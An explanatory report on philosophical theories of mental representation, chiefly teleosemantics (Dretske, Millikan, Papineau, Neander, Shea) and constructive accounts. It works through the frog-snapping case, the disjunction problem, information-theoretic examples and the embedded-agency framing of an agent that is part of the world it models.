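# Teleosemantic and constructive theories of representation in embedded agents

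## What representation is, and what changes when the agent is part of the world

A representation is a state or symbol that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. The usual examples are beliefs, memories and perceptions, along with public things such as sentences and maps. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists all use the word but disagree about what makes a physical thing a representation. A belief that it is raining presumably depends on some arrangement of brain cells, and the puzzle is how that arrangement can be about rain. The modern discussion usually starts from Franz Brentano (1838–1917), who held that being directed at an object in this way is what distinguishes mental states.

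Two families of theory try to solve the puzzle. In teleosemantic theories (from the Greek *telos*, purpose), a state's meaning comes from what selection, training or some other optimizing process shaped it to do. In constructive theories, meaning comes from how an agent builds the state from action, prediction and choice. Both must account for the fact that real agents are part of the world they represent.

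### A cat that was not there

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* shows how the main terms differ. Out of the corner of your eye, you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and mistake it for a cat. The representation is your brain state, which is of a kind that cats normally cause. Its content is what it is about, as opposed to the cells that carry it, and here the content is *cat*. Its target is the paper, which is what you applied it to on this occasion. You have misrepresented the paper because the content does not match the target.

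A state can misrepresent only if it keeps its content when the world doesn't match it. If your cat state had switched to meaning *crumpled paper* the moment some paper triggered it, you would have made no mistake. Many philosophers therefore treat the capacity for error as essential to representation. Smoke in a forest means fire in some sense, but it cannot be wrong, because there is no smoke unless something is burning.

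People often compare beliefs to a map and the world to its territory. On this occasion, your map of the street shows a cat where the street has paper, and drawing a cat on the map doesn't put one in the street. The comparison can also mislead, because a printed map gets its meaning from the people who draw and read it, and nobody reads the map in your head. The theories in this report are about the meaning that thoughts have without getting it from anyone.

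In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) asked for a condition C such that a state R represents a situation S if and only if C holds, with C stated without words like "means" or "intends". Resemblance, correlation and causation all seem like natural candidates for C.

### Resemblance and correlation

Fodor gives two reasons to doubt that a drawing represents a cat because it looks like one. First, resemblance runs both ways. If a portrait resembles its sitter, the sitter also resembles the portrait, but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait. Second, resemblance doesn't single out one object. The concept *this tiger* is about one animal, no matter how similar another tiger is to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the second problem with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks like both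 women but is only of Judy, and it would still be of her even if it had come out looking little like her.

Accidental resemblance is also common. Fodor imagines the wind tracing marks in desert sand that look just like a line of English but are not a sentence. Some later theorists bring resemblance back as a match in structure between map and world, but they add a condition about why the match exists.

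Correlation looks more promising. You can learn about the weather from a barometer because its readings vary with the weather. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this kind of dependence in 1981, borrowing from the mathematical theory of information. The standard measure in that theory is mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one variable reduces your uncertainty about another, on average. For variables X and Y it is

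I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

where the sum runs over every pair of values and p(x, y) is the probability of the pair. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

Suppose you keep a record of the weather and the barometer for 100 days, with these invented figures:

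| | Barometer low | Barometer high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Fair | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

We can first guess the weather from the barometer. We measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0.811 bits when the probability of a storm is 25%. On the 40 days when the barometer is low, a storm is as likely as not, so the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. On the 60 days when it is high, the probability of a storm is one in twelve, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.414 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.414 = 0.648 bits, so the barometer reduces uncertainty by 0.811 − 0.648 = 0.163 bits.

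You can also guess the barometer reading from the weather. Your uncertainty about the reading starts at 0.971 bits and drops to 0.722 on stormy days and 0.837 on fair ones, or 0.808 on average. The reduction is 0.971 − 0.808 = 0.163 bits, the same as before. The two results agree for any figures in the table because swapping x and y doesn't change the formula.

So the storm carries exactly as much information about the barometer's dial as the dial carries about the storm. Fodor points out that you can find out about the barometer from the weather, but surely the weather does not represent the barometer. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how several sciences use the word "representation", and they likewise conclude that if carrying information were enough for representation, causes would represent their effects just as effects represent their causes.

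Conditional probabilities do have a direction. In the table, a low reading is 80% likely given a storm, while a storm is only 50% likely given a low reading. But nothing in the table marks either probability as the one that confers meaning.

Mutual information can't account for misrepresentation either. If the labels on the dial are swapped, so that it reads "high" when it used to read "low", the mutual information is still 0.163 bits, because the formula ignores which value goes with which. But anyone who trusts the dial will be misled. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where things are, yet the wearer's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

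### Too many causes

Causation avoids some of these problems. It has a direction, and it holds between particular things, so if one tiger left these prints, another tiger did not. Fodor thought some kind of causal theory was the best hope for explaining content, even though he did more than anyone to show what was wrong with the existing ones. According to the crude version, a state represents whatever causes it.

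Suppose horses trigger a certain state in your head, and on a dark night a cow triggers it too. *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (Rupert, 1999) discusses this case. We would naturally say that you mistook a cow for a horse. On the crude theory, however, the state represents cows as well as horses because both cause it, so its content is *horse or cow*. The animal in front of you is a horse or a cow, so you made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every other case, so the theory implies that nobody ever misrepresents anything.

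Fodor calls this the disjunction problem. In his general version, a state R is usually caused by situations of type S and occasionally by situations of another type, T. The T cases are supposed to be errors, but R correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone. If the best correlation fixes the content, then R represents "S or T", and the T cases are not errors.

The path from the animal to the brain also contains surplus causes. The horse reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off the detector, so the crude theory doesn't explain why the state is about the horse rather than the image. Other causes involve no mistake. Asking someone what kind of animal is named Fido will make them think of a dog, even though they haven't mistaken the question for a dog.

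Dretske's solution is to let a learning period fix the state's content. During that period, a teacher makes sure that only horses set off the state, so its content is *horse*. If a cow sets it off later, that is an error. Fodor replies that a cow would have set it off during the lessons too if one had wandered in, so the training tied the state to horses or cows, even though the learner met only horses. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the learner. But then the teacher's intentions settle the content, and a theory of content has to explain intentions too.

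Rupert instead compares natural kinds by how often their members make you think "horse", as a share of all the occasions on which they make you think of anything. Horses might score above 99% on this test even if they cause only 5% of your "horse" thoughts, with conversation and reasoning prompting most of the rest. Cows score very low because they nearly always make you think "cow", which resolves the dark-night case. But Rupert limits the test to simple terms whose reference doesn't depend on the thinker's own intentions, and he doubts that an adult's "horse" is usually one of them.

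Fodor later proposed asymmetric dependence. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* summarizes it, cows would not set off the state unless horses did, but horses would set it off even if cows did not. The proposal has drawn many objections, and no method of sorting the causes is generally accepted.

The most fruitful repair is to hold that a state represents whatever causes it under normal conditions, which exclude a dark night. Fodor asks what makes conditions normal, and he compares a thermometer with a coin in his pocket. The coin's width varies with both his body heat and the air temperature. If either is held fixed, the width tracks the other, and there seems to be no fact about which one the coin "really" registers. By contrast, everyone agrees that the thermometer registers air temperature and that a good vacuum in the tube is a background condition.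 The difference is that the thermometer has a purpose, but that purpose comes from the people who made it, so it doesn't help explain minds. If nature contained purposes that nobody intended, they might be enough to distinguish normal from abnormal causes.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

In all these cases, the horse or the storm is separate from the state that represents it. Much of the formal theory of rational agents starts from the same separation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate it with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never needs to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is separate from its environment in the same way. It assigns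 a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself.

Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is a physical part of the environment she models and acts on. She is made of the same sort of stuff as everything around her, and no screen or controller marks the boundary between her and the world.

Emmy is part of the world she models, and her model has to fit inside her, so it must leave out nearly everything. The true state of the world may not even be among the possibilities she can consider. A theory of content then has to distinguish a wrong model from one that is merely coarse, which is harder here than it was with the paper cat.

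The model also has to include Emmy, because her brain and the model in it are part of the world. A complete model would therefore have to contain a complete model of itself. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent cannot fit inside its own head, so any model Emmy has of herself will be partial.

A belief can also change the thing it is about, whereas your seeing a cat did nothing to the paper. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and lay the road so as to prove it wrong. No map of that road can be accurate, however careful the mapmaker is. It would be nearly as awkward if the builders followed the map. Any route would then turn out correct and the map would correlate perfectly with the road, but the drawing would look as much like a plan as a map.

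### The two families

Teleosemantic theorists hold that a state's content depends on function, meaning what the state or the system using it is supposed to do. Most of them explain function by selection, so that an item's function is the effect for which earlier items of its kind survived or were copied. An item can therefore have a function it fails to perform. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and a horse detector can still mean *horse* when a cow sets it off. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a state's function depends on the downstream parts of the system that use it, as well as on where the state came from. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), teleosemantics explains what fixes content in a system that is already organized to use it, but leaves open how such a system first arises.

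Constructive theorists hold that a state gets its content from the way the agent builds it and uses it to act and predict, not from a ready-made link to an outside object. On a simple version, to see a cat is to expect that it will turn its head if you call and run if you step towards it. If you step forward and the "cat" lifts on a gust of wind and flattens itself against a fence, your expectations have failed. You have found the error without comparing your representation with the world from somewhere outside both, which an embedded agent cannot do. A good mechanical cat that turns and runs on cue is harder for the theory to handle, because every expectation succeeds and you are still wrong about what is in the street. A constructive theorist therefore has to explain what makes your state about cats when everything you have checked would also be true of the machine.

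## How natural selection can fix what a state represents

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but biologists treat pumping as its function and the noise as a side effect. Teleosemantic theories explain this difference by the heart's evolutionary history, since hearts had no designer whose intentions could explain it. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants because their blood circulated, while the noise made no difference to how many they left. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, meaning the effect of earlier hearts that explains why animals have hearts today.

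If brain states have selected functions too, these might answer Fodor's question about what makes conditions normal.

### Functions that an item can fail to perform

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a man grips a live electric pole. The current runs through him because he is gripping the pole, and he is still gripping it because the current keeps him from letting go. Wright's formula therefore implies that the function of his grip is to let the current through. The formula also has trouble accounting for malfunction, since pumping is not a result of a heart that has stopped.

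Most teleosemantic theorists now refer to selection directly. In 1991, Karen Neander defined an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favor the genes for that organ. The man's grip has no such ancestry. A failing heart keeps its function because the definition refers to what earlier hearts did, not what it can do now.

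On a rival definition, which goes back to Robert Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to what the whole system does. A heart that can't pump makes no such contribution, so the definition needs a further standard to count the heart as failing. Some philosophers suggest a statistical standard, on which a part malfunctions when it does less than is typical of its kind. But as Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*, nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, and nobody concludes that their function is to die. An item can fail most of the time and keep its function, as long as its rare successes explain why there are more of its kind.

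Defining function by history has some odd results. Penguins descend from birds that flew, so if all past selection counted, their flippers would still be for flying. Many theorists therefore count only recent selection. A creature that formed by accident would have no functions, which is the starting point of the Swampman objection.

Selection also works on inherited mechanisms, whereas we want to know about a brain state that one animal has for a moment. Ruth Millikan connects the two with derived functions. An octopus's skin may take on a pattern that no octopus has worn before. The mechanism that makes such patterns has the function of hiding the animal, and the new pattern derives from it the function of hiding this octopus against this patch of seabed. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, adds that producing mechanisms sometimes work under abnormal conditions, so their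 products can't always do what they are for. A brain state might likewise have the function of matching something in the world and fail to match it. (Learning can give states functions too.)

### What makes a frog snap

Philosophers have argued about these ideas mostly with one example, a frog that flicks out its tongue at small moving things. The frog's visual system is the producer, the mechanism that makes a brain state we can call R. The machinery that aims and fires the tongue is the consumer, the mechanism that uses R to guide behavior. Philosophers disagree about whether R means *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*.

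In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded the activity of single fibers in the frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. One type of fiber responded strongly to a small dark object moving about in its part of the visual field. The fiber did not respond when the researchers moved a color photograph of the frog's habitat. It responded when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibers bug perceivers, although they had not used a bug in this test.

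*The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior* (1974) summarizes Jörg-Peter Ewert's behavioral tests on toads. He put a toad in a glass container, moved dark shapes around it, and counted how often it turned towards them as if to catch prey. The toad turned often towards a narrow bar moving in the direction of its length, as a worm does, but rarely or never when the same bar was held upright and moved sideways. Its response therefore depends on how a thing's shape relates to its motion, so "small, dark and moving" only roughly describes what triggers it.

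Suppose we have a record of 100 snaps by an ancestral frog. Each snap uses one unit of energy, and each edible catch yields ten.

| Target | Snaps | Net gain per snap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 40 | 9 | 360 |
| Edible beetle | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Drifting speck | 50 | −1 | −50 |

All the targets were small, dark and moving, and R occurred every time. Half of the snaps were wasted, but the frog still had a net gain of 400 units, so a mechanism like this could easily spread.

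### Four theories of one brain state

Fred Dretske's later theory, which builds on his work on information, holds that a state's content is what the state has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and the probability of C given R is one, so long as certain background conditions are in place. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring doorbells in the neighborhood. If squirrels start pressing the buttons, a ring no longer indicates a visitor. A state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, so indication can't be false. On Dretske's account, error occurs when a state fails to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

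In our record, the probability of food given R is only 50%, so R does not indicate food. The probability of a small dark moving thing given R is 100%, so R could have the function of indicating that. R would indicate food if we counted the absence of specks as a background condition, but we would need a reason to do so other than getting the answer we want. R also indicates a small moving patch of shade on the frog's retina, again with a probability of 100%, so the problem of surplus causes remains.

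Dretske saw the difficulty in a simpler organism. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. The bacteria have made an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north.

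In 1986, Dretske proposed to solve this by requiring learning. He argued that if an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, its state doesn't correspond to any fixed list of nearer signals, so the state must be about the thing itself. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete when the animal dies, because it can learn no more. The requirement would also deny content to unlearned perceptual states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general condition by 1988.

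Millikan starts with the consumer of R, which is the tongue machinery. Frogs still have this machinery because it fed their ancestors. For it to do so in the usual way, there had to be food where and when R occurred, so R means that there is food here now. Millikan calls the presence of food a Normal condition, with a capital N because it is the condition that explains past success and need not be the most frequent one.

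In our record, the whole gain of 450 units comes from 50 snaps at targets that, unlike the specks, the frog could eat. *Fly* is too narrow because it leaves out the beetles, which provided 90 units, while *small dark moving thing* is too broad because it includes the specks, which only used up the frog's energy. On Millikan's theory, then, the frog misrepresents every speck it snaps at.

Millikan also answers the problem of the retinal image by pointing out that images don't feed frogs. This answer is not quite complete, since no frog would have caught anything without the image. Oxygen was just as necessary, but Millikan's defenders can exclude it because it is there whether or not R occurs. They can't exclude the image for the same reason, because it comes and goes with R.

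The first version of David Papineau's theory begins with desires. A desire's content is the effect for which natural selection or learning favored it. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If I want food and a certain belief leads me to the fridge, the belief means that there is food in the fridge, because that would make the trip succeed.

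Real actions depend on several beliefs at once, such as where the fridge is and whether I can walk there. Papineau therefore applies the formula to whole sets of beliefs and finds the content of one belief by comparing the sets that include it. But even a complete set of true beliefs doesn't guarantee success, which also depends on gravity and other things I may have no beliefs about. Critics have also asked about new desires, such as wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, which have no history of selection. Papineau can reply that these desires combine older concepts that do have a history, although nobody has worked out the details.

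Frogs may not have separate beliefs and desires, and for years Papineau doubted that their states have any determinate content. But the general formula in his 2016 chapter covers frogs too. Suppose a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behavior B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures B brings about E. For the frog, B is snapping. If E is getting food into the frog, C is that there is food in front of it.

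The frog's tongue machinery helps it survive and leave offspring as well as get food, so we need a reason to say that its function is only to get food. Papineau distinguishes an item's specific function from its further effects. A heart's specific function is to pump blood, and if the blood carries no oxygen, the fault may be in the lungs. Similarly, if a frog catches a fly and can't digest it, the fault is in the stomach. This distinction depends on our being able to divide the animal into parts with separate jobs.

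Neander starts with the producer. She holds that a perceptual system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and that those states represent those things. A frog's visual system responds to size, shading and movement, so R occurs for a fly and for any speck that looks like one. No frog's visual system has ever responded to nutritional value as such, and selection can't favor a mechanism for a sensitivity that none of its predecessors had. On her account, R therefore means something like *small dark moving thing*, and Ewert's results would let us fill in the details for toads.

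Her theory needs to exclude the retinal image, so she gives a condition in two parts. R represents C, and not some nearer cause, if

1. selection favored the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. if selection also favored it for producing R in response to the nearer cause, this was because responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

A frog responds to things in the pond by responding to the light that reaches its eye, not the other way around, so the frog's state represents those things rather than the light.

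On this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a speck has made no error, but frogs can still misrepresent. Those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain that helps process vision, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are not small dark moving things.

The table sets out what each theory implies for R.

| Theory | What R means | Is a healthy frog wrong about a speck? |
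|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Small dark moving thing, though the retinal image is hard to exclude | No |
| Millikan | Food | Yes |
| Papineau | Food on the 2016 account, nothing determinate on the earlier one | Yes, on the 2016 account |
| Neander | Small dark moving thing | No |

None of the four gives *fly*, but Manolo Martínez defends an answer of that sort. He argues that R represents the natural kind that explains why being small, dark and moving so often goes together with being nutritious.

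### The indeterminacy objection

Fodor argued that a theory based on selection could not choose between these answers. If the flies in a pond are the only small dark moving things there, snapping at flies is exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. We could describe the mechanism's function either way, and if the content depends on which description we choose, then no natural fact determines it.

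The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, so it can distinguish between features that always occur together. Pumping and thumping are inseparable in a heart, but only pumping helped animals survive. Similarly, eating flies helped frogs survive because the flies were nutritious, not because they belonged to a particular order of insects.

This answers Fodor's original case, but Neander found a harder one. Suppose a gene spread among antelopes because it altered their hemoglobin, which increased their oxygen uptake and so let them move to higher ground, where richer pasture improved their health. All of these effects helped the gene spread, so knowing that selection depends on causes isn't enough to identify which of them is the function. The frog's case is similar. Responding to small dark moving things helped frogs catch prey, which fed them and helped them leave offspring, so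 the prey's being small and dark and its being nutritious both contributed to selection.

Each of the four theories has a rule for choosing a link in this chain, so each can avoid the objection, but they choose different links. The experiments don't show which theory is right. Lettvin and Ewert found which features trigger the response, and Millikan can accept all their findings because she never denied that frogs detect food by its looks.

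Critics have instead tried to show that her rule has absurd results. A frog gains nothing from eating a fly that gives it a fatal infection, or from eating a harmless one if a crow is about to eat the frog. The past successes all involved uninfected food with no crow nearby, so perhaps R means *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan replies that R could mean something so specific only if the frog's visual system picked up signals carrying the information that the food is uninfected, and that there are no such signals. But a small moving patch on the retina raises the probability that uninfected food is present, just as it does for food in general. If that is enough to carry information, her reply doesn't obviously exclude *uninfected* from what R means, and if more is needed, it may exclude *food* as well.

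Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers are out of their way. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here, and the kimu never represent red. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and it would happily walk up to a red flag planted among a crowd of them.

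Millikan accepts this result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. Neander's theory gives the content *red*, which seems right, because to predict where a kimu will go we need to know that it is following red things. The snorf explain why there are kimu like this, which is a separate question from where a kimu will go.

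The same distinction applies to the frog. Neander argues that scientific explanations of vision begin with the visible surfaces of things, and Ewert's toads are a good example. A toad turns towards one bar and not another because of the bar's shape and motion. Food can't explain the difference, since neither bar was food. But we do need to mention food to explain why snapping keeps frogs alive. Nicholas Agar combines the two kinds of description and says that R means *small dark moving food*.

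Other philosophers think that R has no single content. Karl Bergman compares this indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and suggests that it explains why philosophers still disagree about what the frog's state represents. This view seems reasonable for the frog, which behaves the same way whichever content we assign to R. It would be much harder to accept for people. You can believe that there is a fly in your soup without believing that it is food, so at least some human beliefs must be more definite than R.

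### States that describe and direct

So far we have treated R as a kind of report, but it also makes the frog do something. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference between these two roles with a grocery list. If the list doesn't match what is in your bag, you need to change what is in the bag if you are using the list to shop, but the list is wrong if you are using it as an inventory. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A descriptive representation, like a belief, is meant to match the world, and a directive one, like an intention, is meant to make the world match it.

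Millikan proposes that some representations describe and direct at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. On her theory, R describes food as being at a certain place and directs the frog to snap there. The description is false if there is only a speck, whereas if there is a fly and the tongue misses, the description is true but the frog has not carried out the directive.

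R is also simpler than a belief joined to a desire. If you believe there are flies in the kitchen, you have to combine that belief with a goal to work out whether to close the window, buy a trap or do nothing. A frog with R needs no such reasoning, because R has only one use. If the earliest representations were like this, animals could have had states with content before they had separate beliefs and desires, which Papineau's original theory could not easily allow.

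On Millikan's theory, the content of a descriptive state depends on what its consumers do with it. If that is enough to make R directive, then perhaps every descriptive state is also directive, and the distinction between descriptive and directive states disappears. Millikan could reply that a belief has too many uses to direct any one of them. But then we need to know how its uses fix its content when it isn't tied to any single response, and the frog example doesn't show us how.

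### Whether success and failure amount to truth and falsehood

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in books of 2013 and 2017, accept much of this account. They agree that selection shaped the frog's inner states to guide its responses to particular things, and that those states can fail to perform this function. But they deny that the states represent those things truly or falsely. A state can have the function of directing the tongue to the fly without having the function of representing that a fly is there. In their view, content in the full sense requires social practices.

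Mann and Pain (2021) reply in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that this objection combines two demands: that a representation must be able to be true or false, and that it must present its object in a particular way, as when you think of the same man under two names.

Many critics argue that teleosemantics can't meet the demand for truth because it merely adds function to correlation. Smoke correlates with fire, but even if something had the job of producing smoke whenever there was a fire, the smoke would not be a true statement about the fire. Mann and Pain grant that Dretske's and Neander's theories can reasonably be read that way, and base their defense on Millikan's. On her theory, selection shaped the producer and the consumer to work together, and their joint functions determine what R is supposed to correspond to. R is true if there is a fly in front of the frog and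 false if there is only a shadow. This difference explains why one snap feeds the frog and another doesn't.

This does more than redescribe success and failure, though Hutto and Myin might disagree, because a representation can be true or false independently of either. Suppose the frog's visual system misfires and produces R just as a fly happens to pass. R is true, though the producer was not working properly. In Papineau's reverse case, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. Its belief was false, but it got its drink. We therefore need a condition that is separate from whether the mechanism worked and whether the animal succeeded, and this condition already behaves much as a truth condition should.

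John Haugeland thought that biological functions could not account for an error made by a whole species when its detectors are working normally. He imagines a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds' detector also responds to a certain pattern of red and green stripes, although striped butterflies are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argues that, because the detector is working as it normally does in these birds, we can say at most that its design has a limitation, not that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow.

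Mann and Pain answer that Haugeland never shows that functions could not supply the further standard he wants. The theories above seem to allow a more direct answer. Avoiding yellow butterflies helped the birds' ancestors, while avoiding striped ones only made them miss meals. So on Neander's theory, selection favored the detector for responding to yellow, not to stripes, and every bird that avoids a striped butterfly misrepresents it as yellow. On Millikan's theory, the state means something closer to *poisonous*, which is also false of striped butterflies.

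Mann and Pain suspect that the remaining dispute about truth may be verbal, since both sides agree on how the frog works and on what counts as a failure. The demand about ways of presenting an object is a real difference between the sides. They illustrate it with Fred, who reads in the morning paper that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that his neighbor Sam Clemens has died, and Fred is upset, not knowing that the two were the same man. If the content of his belief is just the condition under which it is true, he learned nothing new from the grocer, and it is hard to see why he is upset.

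Hutto and Myin conclude that content must include how Fred thinks of the man. Mann and Pain instead explain his reaction using Millikan's later work on concepts. Fred has two mental structures whose function is to track the same man. One is connected with the name "Twain" and the other with his neighbor's face and name. The grocer's news reached the second structure, and the newspaper's did not. Fred's two beliefs are therefore different states with the same content, and they can affect him differently.

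## How learning and training give states new contents

Teleosemantic theories need some way for a state to get a new function within one lifetime. Mechanics can recognize a carburetor, the part that mixes fuel with air in older engines, but natural selection never favored a brain state for recognizing carburetors, because none of our ancestors survived by doing so. If natural selection were the only source of selected functions, these theories would imply that nobody can think about carburetors.

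### Where new functions could come from

Millikan answers that a new state can derive its function from the mechanism that made it, as the octopus's new skin pattern does. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, reports her example of the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar dances at an angle to the vertical that matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, and other bees fly off at that angle to the sun. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5° before, a dance at that angle has the function of sending bees off at 42.5° to the sun, because selection favored the general rule that connects angles with directions.

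Some learning may work in the same way. Babies prefer looking at faces, and they plausibly have a mechanism whose function is to keep track of people by their faces. When a baby learns to recognize a new neighbor, its new state derives the function of tracking that neighbor, even if nobody has rewarded the baby for it. But we have no inherited mechanism for tracking engine parts. An apprentice learning to recognize a carburetor has to rely on general learning mechanisms, such as the one that lets a dog associate a bell with food, whose function is only to pick up useful patterns. A state that derives its function from such a mechanism is supposed to track something useful, but that doesn't determine whether it is supposed to track the carburetor, its shape or the smell of fuel.

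Dretske thought that reward could make the function more specific. Suppose an animal has an inner state that occurs when a peanut is on its left. At first the state has no effect on what the animal does. Then the animal happens to reach left while in that state and gets the peanut. After enough of these rewards, the state makes the animal reach left. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state to control this movement because the state indicated where the peanut was, so indicating this has become its function.

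Recruitment avoids part of Fodor's objection to the learning period. A pebble might have set off the peanut state, as Fodor's wandering cow would have set off the horse state, but reaching for it would have brought no reward and so would not have helped connect the state with the movement. We can therefore exclude pebbles from the state's content without appealing to a teacher's intentions. Shea points out that Dretske's account still assumes the state correlates with peanuts before learning starts, and that the account applies most easily when one state controls one movement. In a brain or an artificial network, many states usually work together, and some only begin to correlate with anything useful as the system learns.

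Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, argues that neural connections can also get functions by competing with one another. In newborn mammals, for instance, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fiber, but soon only one of these connections remains. On Garson's theory, a connection's function is whatever it did that explains why it outlasted its rivals. An item can therefore have a function even if it never makes copies of itself. Garson requires the items to belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Otherwise the hard rocks on a beach would have the function of being hard, because they outlast the soft ones. An apprentice's brain might acquire connections with the function of detecting carburetors in this way, but only if those connections outlasted rivals. Learning that strengthened a connection with no rivals would not give it a function in this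 way.

### Tasks that feedback has stabilized

Shea combines several of these sources in what he calls task functions, which belong to whole systems. An outcome, such as getting food, is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly and something has stabilized it.

In Shea's sense, a system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to different inputs and in different circumstances that could have affected its success. A ball that constantly shook itself would reach the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points, but it would not do so robustly, because it would shake in the same way whatever was around it.

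Stabilization means that producing the outcome in the past helps explain why the system produces it now. Natural selection and feedback during learning can both stabilize an outcome. An outcome can also be stabilized because it keeps an individual organism alive to produce it again. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, changes direction at random when harmful chemicals become more concentrated. This often takes it to safety, so it survives and can change direction again later. Shea also lets deliberate design take the place of stabilization, but not when he explains where content originally comes from, because a designer's purposes already have content.

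These sources can conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that sends electricity directly to the reward centers of its brain. The stimulation doesn't feed the rat or help it breed, so natural selection would not favor the habit. Shea accepts that the rat has a new task function, because feedback has stabilized the habit. But he thinks that talk of representation explains less in such cases than when learning, survival and evolution all favor the same outcome. A strict believer in derived functions would more naturally say that the rat's learning mechanism has gone wrong.

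A system can have a task function without representing anything, so Shea also requires that it have inner parts whose relations to the world help it perform the task. He calls these relations exploitable and discusses two kinds, correlation and structural correspondence.

### A machine that looks for power

A part of a system carries correlational information about a condition in the world if the part's state changes how probable that condition is. In symbols, P(G|F) ≠ P(G), where F is the part's being in a certain state and G is the condition. The correlation is exploitable only if it also holds for a single reason across the cases the system meets. Suppose a shade of green indicates a harmful bacterium on meat and happens to indicate a plant toxin on leaves. Someone who fell ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by luck.

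Shea shows how a correlation can become a content with an imaginary machine that moves along a line. It needs to recharge at a power source, and it has four inner quantities:

| Quantity | What it correlates with |
|---|---|
| r | The machine's position |
| t | The position of the power source |
| δ = t − r | The distance left to travel |
| a | The machine's velocity |

At first t changes at random, and the machine drives to the matching position. When it reaches the power source and recharges, t stays fixed at that value. Suppose this happens at the 70 cm mark, and someone later moves the machine to 30 cm. Then r is 30, t is 70 and δ is 40, so the wheels turn. They slow down as δ shrinks and stop when it reaches zero, at 70 cm. The machine can reach that spot from anywhere on the line, and feedback from recharging explains why it goes there, so reaching the power source is a task function.

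The correlations in the table directly explain how the machine performs this task, while others explain it only indirectly. If a lamp stands at one end of the bench, for example, r also correlates with the brightness around the machine. But this correlation helps explain the machine's success only if we add that brightness varies with position. Shea holds that a part represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains the system's task functions without relying on a further correlation, like the one between brightness and position. He calls this unmediated explanatory information.

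Shea's rule also addresses the problem of surplus causes. The frog's state R correlates with a patch on its retina and with small dark moving things, but neither correlation explains how snapping kept frogs alive unless we add that such things were often food. So Shea's answer is close to Millikan's, but he reaches it without giving a special role to a consumer. This is useful because in many brain circuits no single mechanism is the one that uses a given state.

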